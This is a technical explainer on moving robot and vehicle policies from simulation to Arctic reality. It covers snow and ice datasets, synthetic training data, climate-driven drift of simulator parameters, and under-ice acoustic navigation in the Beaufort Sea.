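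Real success rates are noisy too. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compares policies at different stages of training, with 16 to 27 trials each. If a policy succeeds half the time, 20 trials give a standard error of 11 percentage points, so real and simulated success rates would differ somewhat even if the simulator were perfect. The broad trend was still clear. In one toy-packing test, both rates peaked after 5,000 training steps and had fallen well below that peak by 7,000.

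Developers can also score how realistic the images are. One such score, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the features that a pretrained network finds in real and simulated images. But it can't detect wrong friction, a missing delay or a badly placed camera. PolaRiS scenes are built for high visual fidelity, yet in *SimFoundry*'s tests most policies performed poorly in them, even though some did well in reality. These tests come from the developers of a competing tool, so they may not show PolaRiS at its best.

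### Combining fitting with randomisation

Fitting narrows the range of conditions a policy must handle, and randomisation covers the uncertainty that remains. The vehicle in the earlier example must be able to stop within 20 metres. If its developers know only that friction lies between 0.05 and 1, its highest safe speed is 4.4 m/s. If measurements on the local snow narrow the range to 0.25–0.35, that speed rises to 9.9 m/s.

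Many developers use both methods, as Akkaya and colleagues did with their simulated hand. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend reducing the reality gap as far as possible, training the policy to tolerate the rest, and adjusting the simulator after real tests. They also describe methods that estimate the randomisation range from recorded runs.

That range should include only combinations of values that fit the data. In the snow-resistance example, $a$ could be anywhere from 60 to 80 and $b$ from 10 to 20, but only if $a+2b=100$. Drawing the two independently could produce $a=80$ and $b=20$, and the policy would then train on snow with a resistance of 120 newtons at 2 m/s, which the measurements rule out.

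The most accurate simulator is not always the best one for training. In work cited by Aljalbout and colleagues, Guzman and colleagues chose simulator parameters by how well the resulting controller performed, which worked better than planning with the most likely parameter values. For a vehicle on snow, overestimating friction is usually more dangerous than underestimating it, so a deliberately low value in the simulator may be better.

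A narrow range is safe only where the measurements apply. If the vehicle that now drives at 9.9 m/s meets a patch of ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, it will still be moving at 7.7 m/s after 20 metres of braking. With the original wide range, it would have driven slowly enough to stop in time.

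## Collecting Arctic data and combining it with simulated data

Developers can fit a simulator only to conditions in which someone has recorded a machine operating, so they need recordings from the Arctic. Simulated and generated data can supplement what they collect on scarce field days, but this works much better for some conditions than for others.

### What a field recording needs

A useful recording contains the raw sensor data, a trusted record of the machine's position, labels for what the sensors detected, and notes on the conditions.

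The sensors need a common clock. If a camera's clock is a tenth of a second behind the lidar's, their data are misaligned by 1.4 metres at 50 km/h. For *Boreas Road Trip*, Lisus, Papais and colleagues (2026) used an inertial sensor that they could not connect to the car's main clock, so they jerked the car at the start and end of every recording and matched the jolts in the data from two sensors. Cold also causes hardware faults, such as the dead battery that corrupted the Quebec team's lidar logs.

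The reference position must be more accurate than the software it is used to judge, and it should come from different sensors. Lisus and colleagues combined satellite signals, inertial data and wheel rotation, with corrections from a fixed base station. Under an open sky near a base station, the horizontal error stayed below 2 cm. On a forest route far from any base station, reference positions for the same spot differed by up to 40 cm between runs. In the city centre they differed by up to 80 cm, so the team left that route out of its tests of positioning on a stored map. Many Arctic sites are also far from a base station, and there is no satellite signal under sea ice.

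Labeling the data takes many hours of human work, and some labels are guesses because snow buries things like lane markings. Recording the conditions takes much less work, but the notes are often coarse. *LIORNet* (2026) uses snowfall recordings from South Korea, Denmark and the northern Swedish city of Luleå, and describes the snowfall's intensity by whether a snowfall warning or advisory was in force. Developers can't tell from a regional warning how deep or hard the snow was on a particular road. They need the temperature, light, snowfall and ground surface for every run to find out which combinations of conditions are missing from the data.

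### The main cold-region datasets

The largest recent dataset is Boreas Road Trip, from the University of Toronto. *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020) introduced CADC, a smaller dataset recorded in snow. *How Hard is Snow?* (Tang, Sedwards and colleagues, 2025) extended CADC into CADC+ by pairing the snowy recordings with recordings in clear weather. *LiSnowNet* (2022) describes WADS, a set of lidar scans in which every point is labeled, with separate labels for falling and settled snow. Wang, Yang and colleagues recorded snow and fog in Beijing for *S2R-Bench* (2025) to compare them with simulated versions.

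| Dataset | Place | Time of year | Size | Main sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boreas Road Trip | Canada | December 2024 to September 2025 | 643 km, 60 recordings | Camera, lidar, radar |
| CADC | Waterloo, Ontario | March 2018, February 2019 | Over 20 km, 75 recordings | Cameras, lidar |
| CADC+ | Waterloo, Ontario | Same period | 74 snowy recordings with clear partners | Cameras, lidar |
| WADS | Michigan | Winter | 1,828 labelled scans | Lidar, ordinary and thermal cameras |
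| S2R-Bench | Beijing | December 2023 to January 2024 | 151 labelled sequences, including simulated ones | Camera, lidar, radar |

These datasets contain less snow than their sizes suggest. Lisus and colleagues list snow or snowbanks on only two of their nine routes. The 15 recordings of those routes cover about 106 km, a sixth of the total, and some may have no snow. All the snowy recordings in CADC come from three days, so they cover only a few snowfalls.

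Two Nordic datasets are closer to the Arctic. FinnForest contains camera recordings from Finnish forest roads in summer and winter. The Nordland recordings show the same railway journey of about 730 km through Norway in each of the four seasons, filmed from the front of the train. The line crosses the Arctic Circle, and the repeated footage can be used to test whether software recognises a place under snow. But the train follows a fixed track, so the footage can't be used to study slipping or steering.

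None of these datasets covers sea ice, the high Arctic or driving through the polar night. They also contain little off-road winter driving. The year-long forest recordings from Quebec fill part of that last gap, but they come from 47° north, well south of the Arctic.

### How much harm snow does

Ordinary comparisons of snowy and clear data mix the effect of snow with differences in roads and traffic. Tang and colleagues reduced this problem by pairing each of 74 snowy recordings with the best match from more than 400 clear ones, made with the same vehicle in the same period. For 21 of the snowy recordings they found no close match, so they used clear recordings from similar places, such as a different car park. They then trained a detector to find cars in the lidar data and measured its average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the detector misses cars or makes false detections.

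| Labelled training data | Score in clear weather | Score in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 73.5 | 64.2 |
| Snowy only | 69.2 | 67.4 |

The detector trained on clear weather scored about 9 points lower in snow than in clear weather. Training on snow recovered about 3 of those points. Tang and colleagues conclude that more snowy training data can address the part of the drop caused by unfamiliarity with snow, but not the part caused by noise. Detection in snow was best when about 75% of the training data were snowy, perhaps because snow hardly affected some cars in the snowy test set.

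The amount of data also mattered. The team had labels for only a tenth of the training frames. When it used the detector trained on clear data to label the rest, then trained a new detector on all the frames, the score in snow rose from 64.2 to 67.9. The additional frames contained no snowfall, yet adding them helped slightly more than replacing the clear labelled data with snowy data.

These results do not contradict the Michigan finding that detection improved as snowfall got heavier, because Yang and Bos compared lighter with heavier snowfall, not snow with clear weather. Their explanation was that snow-covered cars return more laser points, but this may not apply everywhere, since the number of points per car in Waterloo was almost the same in snow and in clear weather. The Waterloo results cover only cars and one type of detector.

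Tang and colleagues also tried to make snowy scans clear by using two existing programs to delete the snowflakes. Detectors trained on the cleaned scans scored 66.8 and 68.8 in clear weather, worse than the detector trained on the untouched snowy scans and far worse than the one trained on real clear data. The programs deleted some real points, missed some flakes, and could not restore objects that the flakes had hidden.

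### Whether simulated snow predicts real snow

The S2R-Bench team tested the opposite step, adding artificial snow to recordings made in clear weather. The team trained detectors on clear-weather data, then compared the detectors' scores in real snow with their scores in snow generated by several published methods. The table gives average precision for cars.

| Sensor and weather | Real snow | Simulated snow |
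|---|---|---|
| Lidar, light snow | 54 | 15–33 |
| Lidar, moderate snow | 58 | 19–33 |
| Camera, light snow | 25 | 22–39 |
| Camera, moderate snow | 9 | 15–39 |

The simulated snow degraded lidar more than real snow did and, in moderate snow, degraded the camera less. With one method, the camera scored 39 and the lidar 19 in simulated moderate snow, whereas in real snow the camera scored 9 and the lidar 58, so a developer who relied on that method would have trusted the wrong sensor. Wang and colleagues point out that the simulations also omit ice and water on the sensors and snow on the cars.

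Some of the mismatch may come from the test itself. The real and simulated scenes show different streets, so one set may have been harder even without snow. The method that gave the camera a score of 39 produced the same score for snow, fog and bright light, which suggests it barely changed the images. Simulation did better for radar, which snowflakes affect less. In light snow, two of the three methods came within about 11% of the real score for one of the two radars.

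### Generated training scenes

Artificial snow can be useful for training even when it is a poor test, as long as what a model learns from it also holds in real snow. For *SnowyLane*, Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025) generated 80,000 images of German country roads in a simulator, a quarter of them in summer and the rest at three levels of snow cover. At the highest level, snow completely hides the lane markings and the asphalt. Two lane detectors trained on the summer images were 92% accurate in summer and 4% accurate in heavy snow. After training on the winter images, they reached about 75% in heavy snow.

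That figure measures accuracy within the image. The detectors' accuracy in three dimensions was below 30%, so the team also tried locating the lanes from roadside posts. German posts stand half a metre outside the edge marking, and a lane on these roads is 3.5 metres wide. If two opposite posts are 8 metres apart, the road has $(8-1)/3.5=2$ lanes. The software draws a smooth curve through successive posts and shifts it sideways to find each marking. In heavy snow, using the posts raised the three-dimensional accuracy to as much as 74%.

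Software that found the posts by lidar worked in heavy snow even when trained only on summer scenes, whereas most camera versions failed completely. A post keeps its shape when the ground behind it turns white. But all these tests took place in the simulator, where the posts may be cleaner than real ones after a blizzard. The method also won't help on winter tracks without posts.

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, tested generated weather on real photographs. Their software had to assign each pixel to a class such as road or car. To its clear training photographs they added three kinds of artificial image:

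- clear photographs altered with simple filters, such as blur and colour changes
- simulated scenes that a diffusion model, a type of image generator, had repainted to look more realistic
- clear photographs that another network, trained on matching simulated scenes, had converted to bad weather

The table gives the average overlap between the predicted and true regions, in per cent, on real photographs of snow and night.

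| Added to the clear photographs | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 57.8 |
| Filtered photographs only | 77.8 | 60.6 |
| All three kinds of artificial image | 77.9 | 60.5 |
| Real bad-weather photographs | 82.5 | 62.1 |

Artificial images provided about a sixth of the improvement that real ones did in snow, and more than 60% of it at night. In both cases, filters that need little computing did about as well as the full set. The real photographs also added new streets and objects, an advantage unrelated to weather. Even so, the results suggest that darkness is easier to imitate than snow, at least on streets with artificial light. Polar night on an unlit track could be harder to imitate.

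Artificial weather can also fail to help. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that detectors trained on synthetic fog did slightly worse in real fog than a detector never trained on fog. The paper recommends training on synthetic fog first, then on real data.

Self-driving developers such as Waymo also use generative world models, which can produce driving sequences in rare weather. These models could create combinations that no expedition has recorded, such as a snowstorm at night on sea ice. However, they also learn from recordings, so they can only extrapolate sea ice from whatever ice and snow those recordings contain. As with reconstructed scenes, realistic images don't show that the simulated vehicle slides as far as a real one would.

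### When simulated data can replace real data

For some tasks, simulated data alone can be enough. In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025) trained the same type of navigation policy on real or simulated data and tested each version in 63 runs on a wheeled robot. The robot had to follow indoor routes of 5 to 25 metres by comparing its camera view with stored pictures of the route.

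| Training data | Examples | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1.2 million | 44% |
| Simulated | 1.2 million | 22% |
| Simulated | 12 million | 75% |

With equal amounts of data, real data worked twice as well as simulated data. Ten times as much simulated data, which is easy to generate, worked better than the real data. The team thinks that how the policy was trained in simulation mattered more than the amount of data. During training, the policy sometimes steered the simulated robot itself. Wherever the robot ended up, a program that knew the shortest path supplied the correct next move, so the policy learned to recover from its own mistakes. In a separate comparison, a policy that only copied perfect runs succeeded in 23% of real runs, compared with 80% for one that had practised recovering. In simulation the two scored 87% and 91%, so a simulated test would have shown little of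 the difference.

The "simulated only" policy benefited indirectly from real images, because its image-processing network was distilled from large models that had learned from photographs. When the team substituted a network trained only to classify images, the policy succeeded in 13% of real runs. The team tested only indoors, to stay close to the simulated homes used in training, and the simulator did not model wheel slip. The result is encouraging for practicing recovery in simulation, since practice on real ice would be dangerous, but the simulator would have to match how slippery real ice is.

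### Mixing simulated and real data

Developers who have some real data can train on it together with simulated data. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) minimise a weighted average of the errors on real and simulated examples, like the one that Ben-David and colleagues analysed for two domains. The weight on the real data, $\alpha$, is the probability of drawing a real example at each training step. With 50 real demonstrations and 2,000 simulated ones, pooling the data gives $\alpha=0.024$. With $\alpha=0.5$, training uses each real demonstration 40 times as often as each simulated one.

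Their robot arm had to push a T-shaped block to a target, and they tested each policy in 20 real trials.

| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data only | Successes with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 50 | 10 | 19 |

A policy trained on 150 real demonstrations and no simulated data succeeded in all 20 trials. The best share of real data in the training mix, $\alpha$, varied with the amount of data. Performance fell sharply as $\alpha$ approached zero, so even a small share of real data made a large difference. In further tests, a second simulator took the place of the real world. Adding data from the first simulator eventually stopped helping unless the team also added data from the second.

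In those tests, policies did worse when the simulated images looked exactly like the target ones, because the two environments had different physics and the policy could no longer distinguish them. Giving the policy a label for the environment helped. If simulated snow has the wrong friction, labeling it as simulated may therefore be better than making it look perfect.

Other robot-arm results also favour mixing real and synthetic data. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, reported an average improvement of 38% across tasks for a robot arm and a humanoid, and also found the sampling ratio crucial. In *Real2Render2Real* (2025), one policy placed a mug on a coffee maker in 40% of attempts after training on real data, 53% after synthetic data and 87% after both. A second, larger policy gained nothing from the mixture.

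In *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes*, Zhu, Lin and Wu (2026) trained 13 object detectors on 4,200 real images from Henan province, either alone or with 2,100 or 4,200 synthetic images. Adding 2,100 synthetic images, one for every two real ones, worked best. With equal numbers, the differences between synthetic and real images offset the benefit of the extra data.

That ratio will not suit every dataset, because the best one depends on how realistic the synthetic data are and how much real data there is. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) started from 86 real photographs and found no mixture of real and synthetic images that scored higher than the photographs alone. Adding 25% synthetic images lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.63. Replacing half of the real images with synthetic ones lowered it to 0.37, although that figure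 comes from a single training run. In *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025), by contrast, synthetic images helped most when only 10% of the real data were available. Developers therefore have to find the best ratio by testing several on real images kept out of training, including Arctic ones if the vehicle will work there.

### Cheaper labels

Expeditions can record far more data than is practical to label. Tang and colleagues tested a partial solution on the original snowy recordings. They labelled every tenth training frame, trained a detector on those frames, used it to label the rest, and then trained a final detector on all of them. The final detector scored 70.8, compared with 70.2 for a detector trained on a full set of human labels and 67.4 for one trained only on the human-labelled tenth. The method reduced labelling only for the training data,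 and people still labelled every frame used for testing.

This method needs a first detector that is right most of the time. If that detector never recognises snow-covered snowmobiles, its automatic labels will train the next detector to miss them too.

A vehicle can also produce labels by driving. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Tracking the Invisible*, trained a network to find wheel tracks in snow, which give a vehicle better grip and a path that others have already tested. The recording vehicle had followed existing tracks, so its later satellite positions showed where the tracks ahead of it had been. The team projected those positions back onto each earlier image using the geometry of the camera:

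$$l=K\,[R\mid T]\,P$$

$P$ is a point where a wheel touched the ground, $R$ and $T$ convert it to the camera's viewpoint, $K$ describes the lens and image sensor, and $l$ is the resulting pixel. The network also received thermal images, because packed snow in a track gives off more heat radiation than loose snow. People still had to mark the tracks left by oncoming traffic, which took about 2.5 hours for all 951 images.

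The labels are only as accurate as the recorded position. An error of 40 cm, like the differences on the Boreas forest route, could move a label off a narrow tyre track. The method also records only where the vehicle went, so it can't label thin ice that the driver avoided.

### Choosing what to record next

The first few training runs in a new condition usually improve a model more than the same number of runs in a familiar one. Suppose, as a simplification, that a vehicle's error rate in any condition is $40\%/\sqrt{n+1}$ after $n$ training runs there. The vehicle spends half its time on gravel in daylight, for which it has 99 runs, and a tenth in snow at night, for which it has none. The crew has time for four more runs.

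| Where the crew makes four runs | Error there before | Error there after | Reduction in overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel in daylight | 4.0% | 3.9% | 0.04 points |
| Snow at night | 40% | 17.9% | 2.2 points |

No number of daylight runs could match the four in snow, because even removing the daylight error would reduce the overall error by only 2 points. But if snow at night were rare enough, for example 0.1% of the vehicle's time, the four runs there would reduce the overall error by 0.02 points. Daylight runs would then be the better choice, unless a failure at night did at least twice as much harm as one in daylight.

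A crew planning a whole season can use the same reasoning to divide its runs. Let $q_c$ be the share of working time in condition $c$ and $h_c$ the harm from an error there. If errors fall with the square root of the number of runs $n_c$, the expected harm is lowest when

$$n_c\propto (q_c h_c)^{2/3}$$

If one condition is one-eighth as common as another and errors in both are equally harmful, it should therefore get a quarter as many runs rather than an eighth. Real learning curves will differ from this formula, but diminishing returns are common. In Wei and colleagues' block-pushing tests without simulated data, the first 40 additional demonstrations brought 8 more successes out of 20, and the next 100 brought another 10.

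The runs also have to differ from each other. Four runs on one night have the same snowfall and temperature, so they may be little more useful than one. Four shorter runs on different nights would be better. Tang and colleagues applied the same principle by labelling every tenth frame of every recording instead of all the frames in a tenth of the recordings.

The choice of what to record should also depend on what simulators can reproduce. The results of Shapiro and colleagues suggest that a crew with few field days should spend them on snow and rely more on artificial images for ordinary darkness. Deep snow, slush and refrozen meltwater are good candidates for field runs because simulators represent them poorly. Simulators also represent thin ice poorly, but recording it safely may require an expendable uncrewed machine.

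An expedition crew can carry a ranked list of the combinations of conditions still missing from the data and use it to decide when to collect more, since they can't choose the weather. For example, they can skip a tenth run on a clear afternoon and go out when it starts to snow at two in the morning.

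## Environmental change and how often a simulation must be updated

A simulator can go out of date when the environment changes, because its parameters describe the place as it was when the crew measured it. In an earlier example, developers fitted a slip of 28% to packed snow, so the simulated vehicle advances 72 metres for every 100 commanded. If a spring thaw raises the real slip to 40%, the real vehicle advances only 60 metres, and the simulator overestimates its progress by a fifth.

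Ordinary software checks won't reveal that a simulator no longer matches current conditions. Developers who rerun last winter's tests will get the same scores, because the test recordings haven't changed. A monitor that flags unfamiliar images may also miss the change, since wet snow can look much like dry snow. The error shows up only when someone compares the simulator's predictions with how the vehicle moves now.

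### Seasonal and lasting change

Environmental change is change over time in the place where a system works. Seasonal change returns every year, so earlier recordings can cover it. A lasting trend can bring conditions that no earlier recording contains. Let $x(t)$ be some property of the environment in month $t$, such as water temperature:

$$x(t)=m(t)+s(t)+w(t)$$

Here $m(t)$ is the long-term level, $s(t)$ is a pattern that repeats every 12 months, and $w(t)$ is the weather. The difference from the same month a year earlier is

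$$x(t)-x(t-12)=\left[m(t)-m(t-12)\right]+\left[w(t)-w(t-12)\right]$$

Last January's data are a good guide to this January because the season is the same, so the only differences are a year of trend and the weather. Data from last July are not a good guide to January, as the Quebec team found when it used summer maps in winter.

Developers can average several years to even out the weather, but this makes the data older. An average of the past ten Augusts lags a steady trend by five and a half years. That lag is sometimes harmless. *Arctic Report Card*, an annual scientific review, reports that ice-free Arctic waters warm by about 0.3 °C per decade in August (Druckenmiller, Thoman and Moon, 2025), so the average would be only 0.17 °C too cold. But in August 2025, parts of the Atlantic sector were up to 7 °C warmer than their 1991–2020 average, while the Beaufort Sea was 1–2 °C cooler than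 its own average. Such anomalies matter far more than the trend for a vehicle working in a single summer.

A trend can also shift the seasons. Snow now covers half as much Arctic land in June as it did in the 1960s, so an old June recording may show snow where a vehicle would now drive on wet ground.

### Recent Arctic climate figures

The Arctic had its sixth-warmest year since 1900 in 2026, according to *Arctic Report Card 2026* (Thoman, Moon and Druckenmiller, 2026). The warmest on record was the year from October 2024 to September 2025. Over the past two decades, autumn and winter temperatures in the Arctic have risen more than twice as much as they have worldwide. Yet the winter of 2026 was unusually cold in Alaska, Yukon and the Northwest Territories, so developers who prepare for a warmer Alaska still need data from severe cold.

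The US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) uses satellites to track sea ice extent, the area of ocean with at least 15% ice cover. Arctic extent peaked at 14.29 million square kilometres on 15 March 2026, statistically tying 2025 for the lowest winter peak in 48 years of records, according to NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice record low maximum strikes again* (2026). NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026) reports that extent fell to 4.60 million square kilometres on 12 September and that the 20 lowest minimums on record have all occurred in the last 20 years.

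The decline has varied over time and between regions. In *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, the climate specialist Thoman (2026) puts the typical summer minimum 34% below its early-1980s average but finds no significant trend since 2007. He suggests one reason is that most of the remaining summer ice now lies north of 76° N, where strong sunshine lasts for a much shorter part of the year. In the seas north of Siberia, the minimum has recovered slightly over the past six years, while on the Atlantic side it has been falling since the 1990s.

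The properties of the ice have changed more than its area. Druckenmiller and colleagues report that ice more than four years old has declined by over 95% since the 1980s. Worcester and Ballard (2020) explain in *Ocean acoustics in the changing Arctic* that old ice has a rougher underside and larger ridges, with keels that can reach tens of metres down. An under-ice robot trained in a simulator built from 1980s surveys would practise avoiding deep keels that are now rare. Today's thinner ice also breaks up more easily and responds more to wind, so it is riskier for a ship's route planner to treat floes as stationary.

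### Predictions made from old data

All 20 summer ice minimums since 2006 have been lower than any from 1979 to 2006, so a forecasting model trained on the earlier years would never have encountered one that low. Updating a simulator by extending the long-term trend would have introduced a different error. Worcester and Ballard give a decline in September ice of 12.9% per decade, from a straight line fitted to 1979–2019. At that rate, the ice would have lost about another quarter of its long-term average extent between 2007 and 2026, but Thoman finds no significant trend in the minimum over that period.

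Acoustic experiments measure more directly how quickly a prediction becomes outdated. In 1994, researchers sent very low-pitched sound 2,630 kilometres from an ice camp north of Svalbard to another in the Beaufort Sea. Worcester and Ballard report that the sound passing through the layer of Atlantic water arrived 2.3 ± 1.2 seconds earlier than long-term climate data implied. The researchers inferred that this layer had warmed by about 0.4 °C. By 1999, the travel time over a similar route had fallen by another 2.7 ± 1.3 seconds. A prediction corrected in 1994 would therefore have been about as wrong within five years as the one it replaced.

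These errors are large in absolute terms but small relative to the distance the sound travels. At 1,450 metres per second, 2.3 seconds corresponds to 3.3 kilometres, or 0.13% of the route. Over 3 kilometres, the same proportional error would be about 4 metres, which most underwater robots could tolerate. Warming causes much larger errors when it changes the path the sound takes, as it has in the Beaufort Sea.

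### How warm water bends sound in the Beaufort Sea

Sound travels faster in warmer water and at higher pressure, and it bends towards water where it travels more slowly. In the eastern Arctic, the speed of sound generally increases with depth, so sound repeatedly curves up to the ice, which scatters and absorbs some of it. According to the science magazine Nautilus, sound used to travel in much the same way in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska and western Canada.

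Worcester and Ballard report that a layer of warm Pacific water in the Beaufort Sea has heated up and thickened since 2000. This water enters through the Bering Strait and lies about 40 to 100 metres down, with colder Pacific water beneath it and warmer Atlantic water beneath that. They also report that the cold layer has sunk from a depth of about 150 metres to about 200. Researchers call this layered structure the Beaufort Lens. Sound that enters the cold layer at a shallow angle bends back whenever it approaches the warmer water above or below, so it stays in the layer and loses little energy to the ice.

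During the Cold War, only sound below 30 hertz travelled more than a few hundred kilometres under Arctic ice. A navigation system in the Beaufort Sea has since sent 900-hertz signals more than 400 kilometres through a sound channel. Anyone who planned communications there from the old measurements would badly underestimate the range.

The same layers cause trouble for a vehicle on the wrong side of them. Snell's law gives the bending:

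$$\frac{\cos\theta}{c}=\text{constant along a ray}$$

where $\theta$ is the ray's angle from the horizontal and $c$ is the local sound speed. Suppose a beacon is in cold water where sound travels at 1,435 metres per second, and the speed in the warm layer above reaches 1,445. A ray turns back where $c$ reaches $1435/\cos\theta$. Any ray that leaves the beacon at less than about 6.7 degrees from the horizontal turns back before it gets through the warm layer. A vehicle 2 kilometres away and 100 metres higher lies at an angle of only 2.9 degrees, so little or no sound reaches it directly. It is in a shadow zone.

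### From travel time to distance

An underwater vehicle cannot receive GPS signals, so it often relies on acoustic beacons at known positions. If the vehicle and beacons have synchronised clocks, the travel time $t$ of a signal gives the distance:

$$r=c\,t$$

An underwater vehicle can find its position from its depth, measured by a pressure sensor, and its distances to several acoustic beacons. The usual method calculates each distance from the sound's travel time, assuming a fixed speed of sound $c$. For a travel time of 2 seconds, a speed of 1,440 metres per second gives a distance of 2,880 metres and 1,450 gives 2,900, so using the wrong one of these speeds causes an error of 20 metres.

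How far this moves the estimated position depends on where the beacons are. If the vehicle is in the middle of four beacons and every measured distance is 20 metres too long, the errors largely cancel. If all the beacons are on one side, the estimate is about 20 metres too far from them, which is enough for the vehicle to miss a small recovery hole in the ice.

Assuming the wrong path for a sound signal can cause a far larger error than assuming the wrong sound speed. Suppose a vehicle and a beacon are both 100 metres deep and 2 kilometres apart. A signal that bounces off the ice halfway between them travels 2,010 metres, while one that bounces off a seabed 1,000 metres below them travels 2,828 metres. If the direct signal is missing and the software treats the seabed echo as direct, the calculated distance is 828 metres too long. *A Virtual Ocean framework for environmentally adaptive, embedded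 acoustic navigation* (Bhatt, 2021) reports that ignoring how water layers affect sound can raise errors to hundreds or thousands of metres.

Direct signals can also produce wrong distances. Kogucki and Papalia (2026), in *Characterizing Refraction-Induced Ranging Bias in Underwater Collaborative Localization*, simulated eleven floats that measured their distances from each other for a week. The software multiplied each travel time by the sound speed at the float that sent the signal. If sound traveled more slowly at that float than along most of the signal's path, the calculated distance was too short.

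| Simulated region | Average error | Range of errors | Failed measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaufort Sea | −4.9 m | About ±100 m | 1.0% |
| Fram Strait | +4.0 m | About ±100 m | 6.8% |

The average errors were small, but a single large error could distort the whole position estimate. The positioning software assumed that distance errors had a standard deviation of 1 metre and weighted squared errors accordingly, so one error of 100 metres counted as much as 10,000 errors of 1 metre. The positions were still better than those from odometry alone, but worse than they would have been if sound had travelled in straight lines. The simulation used ocean conditions from a single day in July 2014. It also accepted only direct signals, so it left out the larger errors that echoes can cause.

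### The March 2020 deployment

In March 2020, a team led by Henrik Schmidt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sent an autonomous vehicle under the Beaufort Sea ice during a US Navy exercise. Instead of assuming a fixed sound speed, the team supplied an acoustic model with fresh measurements. MIT News' *Navigating beneath the Arctic ice*, Bhatt's thesis, and Randeni, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A high‐resolution AUV navigation framework with integrated communication and tracking*, describe the main steps:

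1. Researchers at the ice camp lowered probes to measure temperature and salinity at different depths, and calculated the sound speed at each depth.
2. A person used a graphical tool to choose a sound speed profile, which software packed into a short acoustic message for the vehicle.
3. The vehicle sent signals to four buoys on the ice, and the system recorded how long each one took to arrive.
4. The acoustic model traced the paths sound would take from the vehicle's estimated position to each buoy. This gave an effective speed for each path.
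5. The system multiplied each measured travel time by its effective speed, then combined the distances into a position.
6. The vehicle's navigation software combined that position with data from its pressure sensor, its inertial sensors and a sonar that measured its speed relative to the ice.

The effective speed is the straight-line distance in the model divided by the model's travel time. Suppose the estimated position is 2,000 metres from a buoy and the model predicts that the signal will take 1.40 seconds, giving an effective speed of 1,429 metres per second. If the signal takes 1.43 seconds, the vehicle is about 2,043 metres away. The calculation accounts for a bent path without reporting its shape, but it is wrong if the model uses a different path from the one the signal took.

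In *Under-ice acoustic navigation using real-time model-aided range estimation*, Bhatt, Viquez and Schmidt (2022) checked their range-estimation method on signals between buoys with known GPS positions, because the vehicle had no GPS under the ice. They report an average error of about 11 metres at distances of up to 3 kilometres. On a straight 3-kilometre path, a sound speed wrong by about 5 metres per second would cause the same error. The method consistently overestimated distances, which they traced to how it selected paths by their number of bounces.

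Randeni and colleagues report that the vehicle's navigation error was mostly below 15 metres and did not keep growing. After an 11-kilometre untethered run, the team recovered the vehicle through a small hole in the ice. Bhatt and colleagues later recalculated the route with better-selected paths and several sound speed profiles. Their lowest error was 1.84 metres, with a spread of 2.19 metres, but this result was not available during the mission.

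The team also used the measurements to decide where the vehicle should travel. They scored depths by how well a signal would arrive and penalised those with strong echoes, so the vehicle favoured water where communication was likely to work. This was a single deployment, with specialists on the ice to take measurements. A vehicle hundreds of kilometres from any camp would need to take its own measurements.

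### The update cycle

The Beaufort team could correct its predictions by changing an input, because it already had a good model of how sound travels. When the simulator's parameters or the policy are wrong, developers need a longer cycle. For a supply vehicle on a winter track, it might run as follows:

1. Monitor ordinary trips by comparing the vehicle's predicted and actual motion.
2. When the error grows, make test runs at several speeds and on several surfaces, and record the temperature and snow conditions.
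3. Refit the parameters that these runs can identify, and check the result on runs left out of the fit.
4. Retrain the policy in the refitted simulator.
5. Retest it in both old and new conditions, in simulation and then on the real vehicle.
6. Release it to one vehicle first, and keep the previous version ready in case the new one does worse.

Monitoring for small increases in error takes many trips. If the error has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points from trip to trip, the average of nine trips has a standard error of 0.5 points, so a rise of 0.5 points could easily be due to chance. With 36 trips, the standard error falls to 0.25 points.

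Developers also depend on public observations to notice that a region is changing, and these observations have become less secure. Druckenmiller and colleagues warn that US investment in environmental monitoring is shrinking. In August 2026, the US agency NOAA withdrew its support for the *Arctic Report Card*, which continued with help from the American Geophysical Union and a private foundation.

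### How to set the interval

Suppose the error in a simulator's predicted distances is 2% when the crew takes its measurements, grows by 0.5 percentage points a month, and must not exceed 4%. The simulator can be used for

$$\frac{4-2}{0.5}=4\text{ months}$$

The crew has to start each update before it is due. If collecting data, refitting, retraining and testing take two months in all, the crew must begin no later than two months after the previous round of measurements. The new version is already two months old when it is released, so its error has risen from 2% to 3%, and it has only two months before it must be replaced.

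The general rule for the longest time between rounds of measurements is

$$T=\frac{E_{\max}-E_0}{g}-L$$

where $E_0$ is the starting error, $E_{\max}$ the limit, $g$ the monthly growth and $L$ the preparation time. With two months of preparation, the result is very sensitive to the growth rate.

| Growth per month | Limit reached after | Start next measurements within |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 8 months | 6 months |
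| 0.5 points | 4 months | 2 months |
| 0.8 points | 2.5 months | 2 weeks |
| 1 point | 2 months | Cannot keep up |

Halving the growth from 0.5 to 0.25 points a month triples the time between measurements. At 1 point a month, each version reaches the limit on the day of its release, so the developers must shorten the preparation, restrict where the vehicle drives or find a way to measure the changing quantity during each trip. If they know only that growth is between 0.25 and 0.8 points a month, they should plan for 0.8 until monitoring gives a better estimate.

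The rule assumes that the error grows steadily, but the first heavy snowfall could raise the error from 2% to 5% overnight, which a fixed update schedule cannot prevent. Since snow returns every year, the developers can prepare a winter version of the simulation in advance and switch to it when snow covers the ground. They then need to correct that version only for lasting change and unusual weather. If its January error grows by 0.5 percentage points a year, the same starting error and limit allow four years between updates instead of four months.

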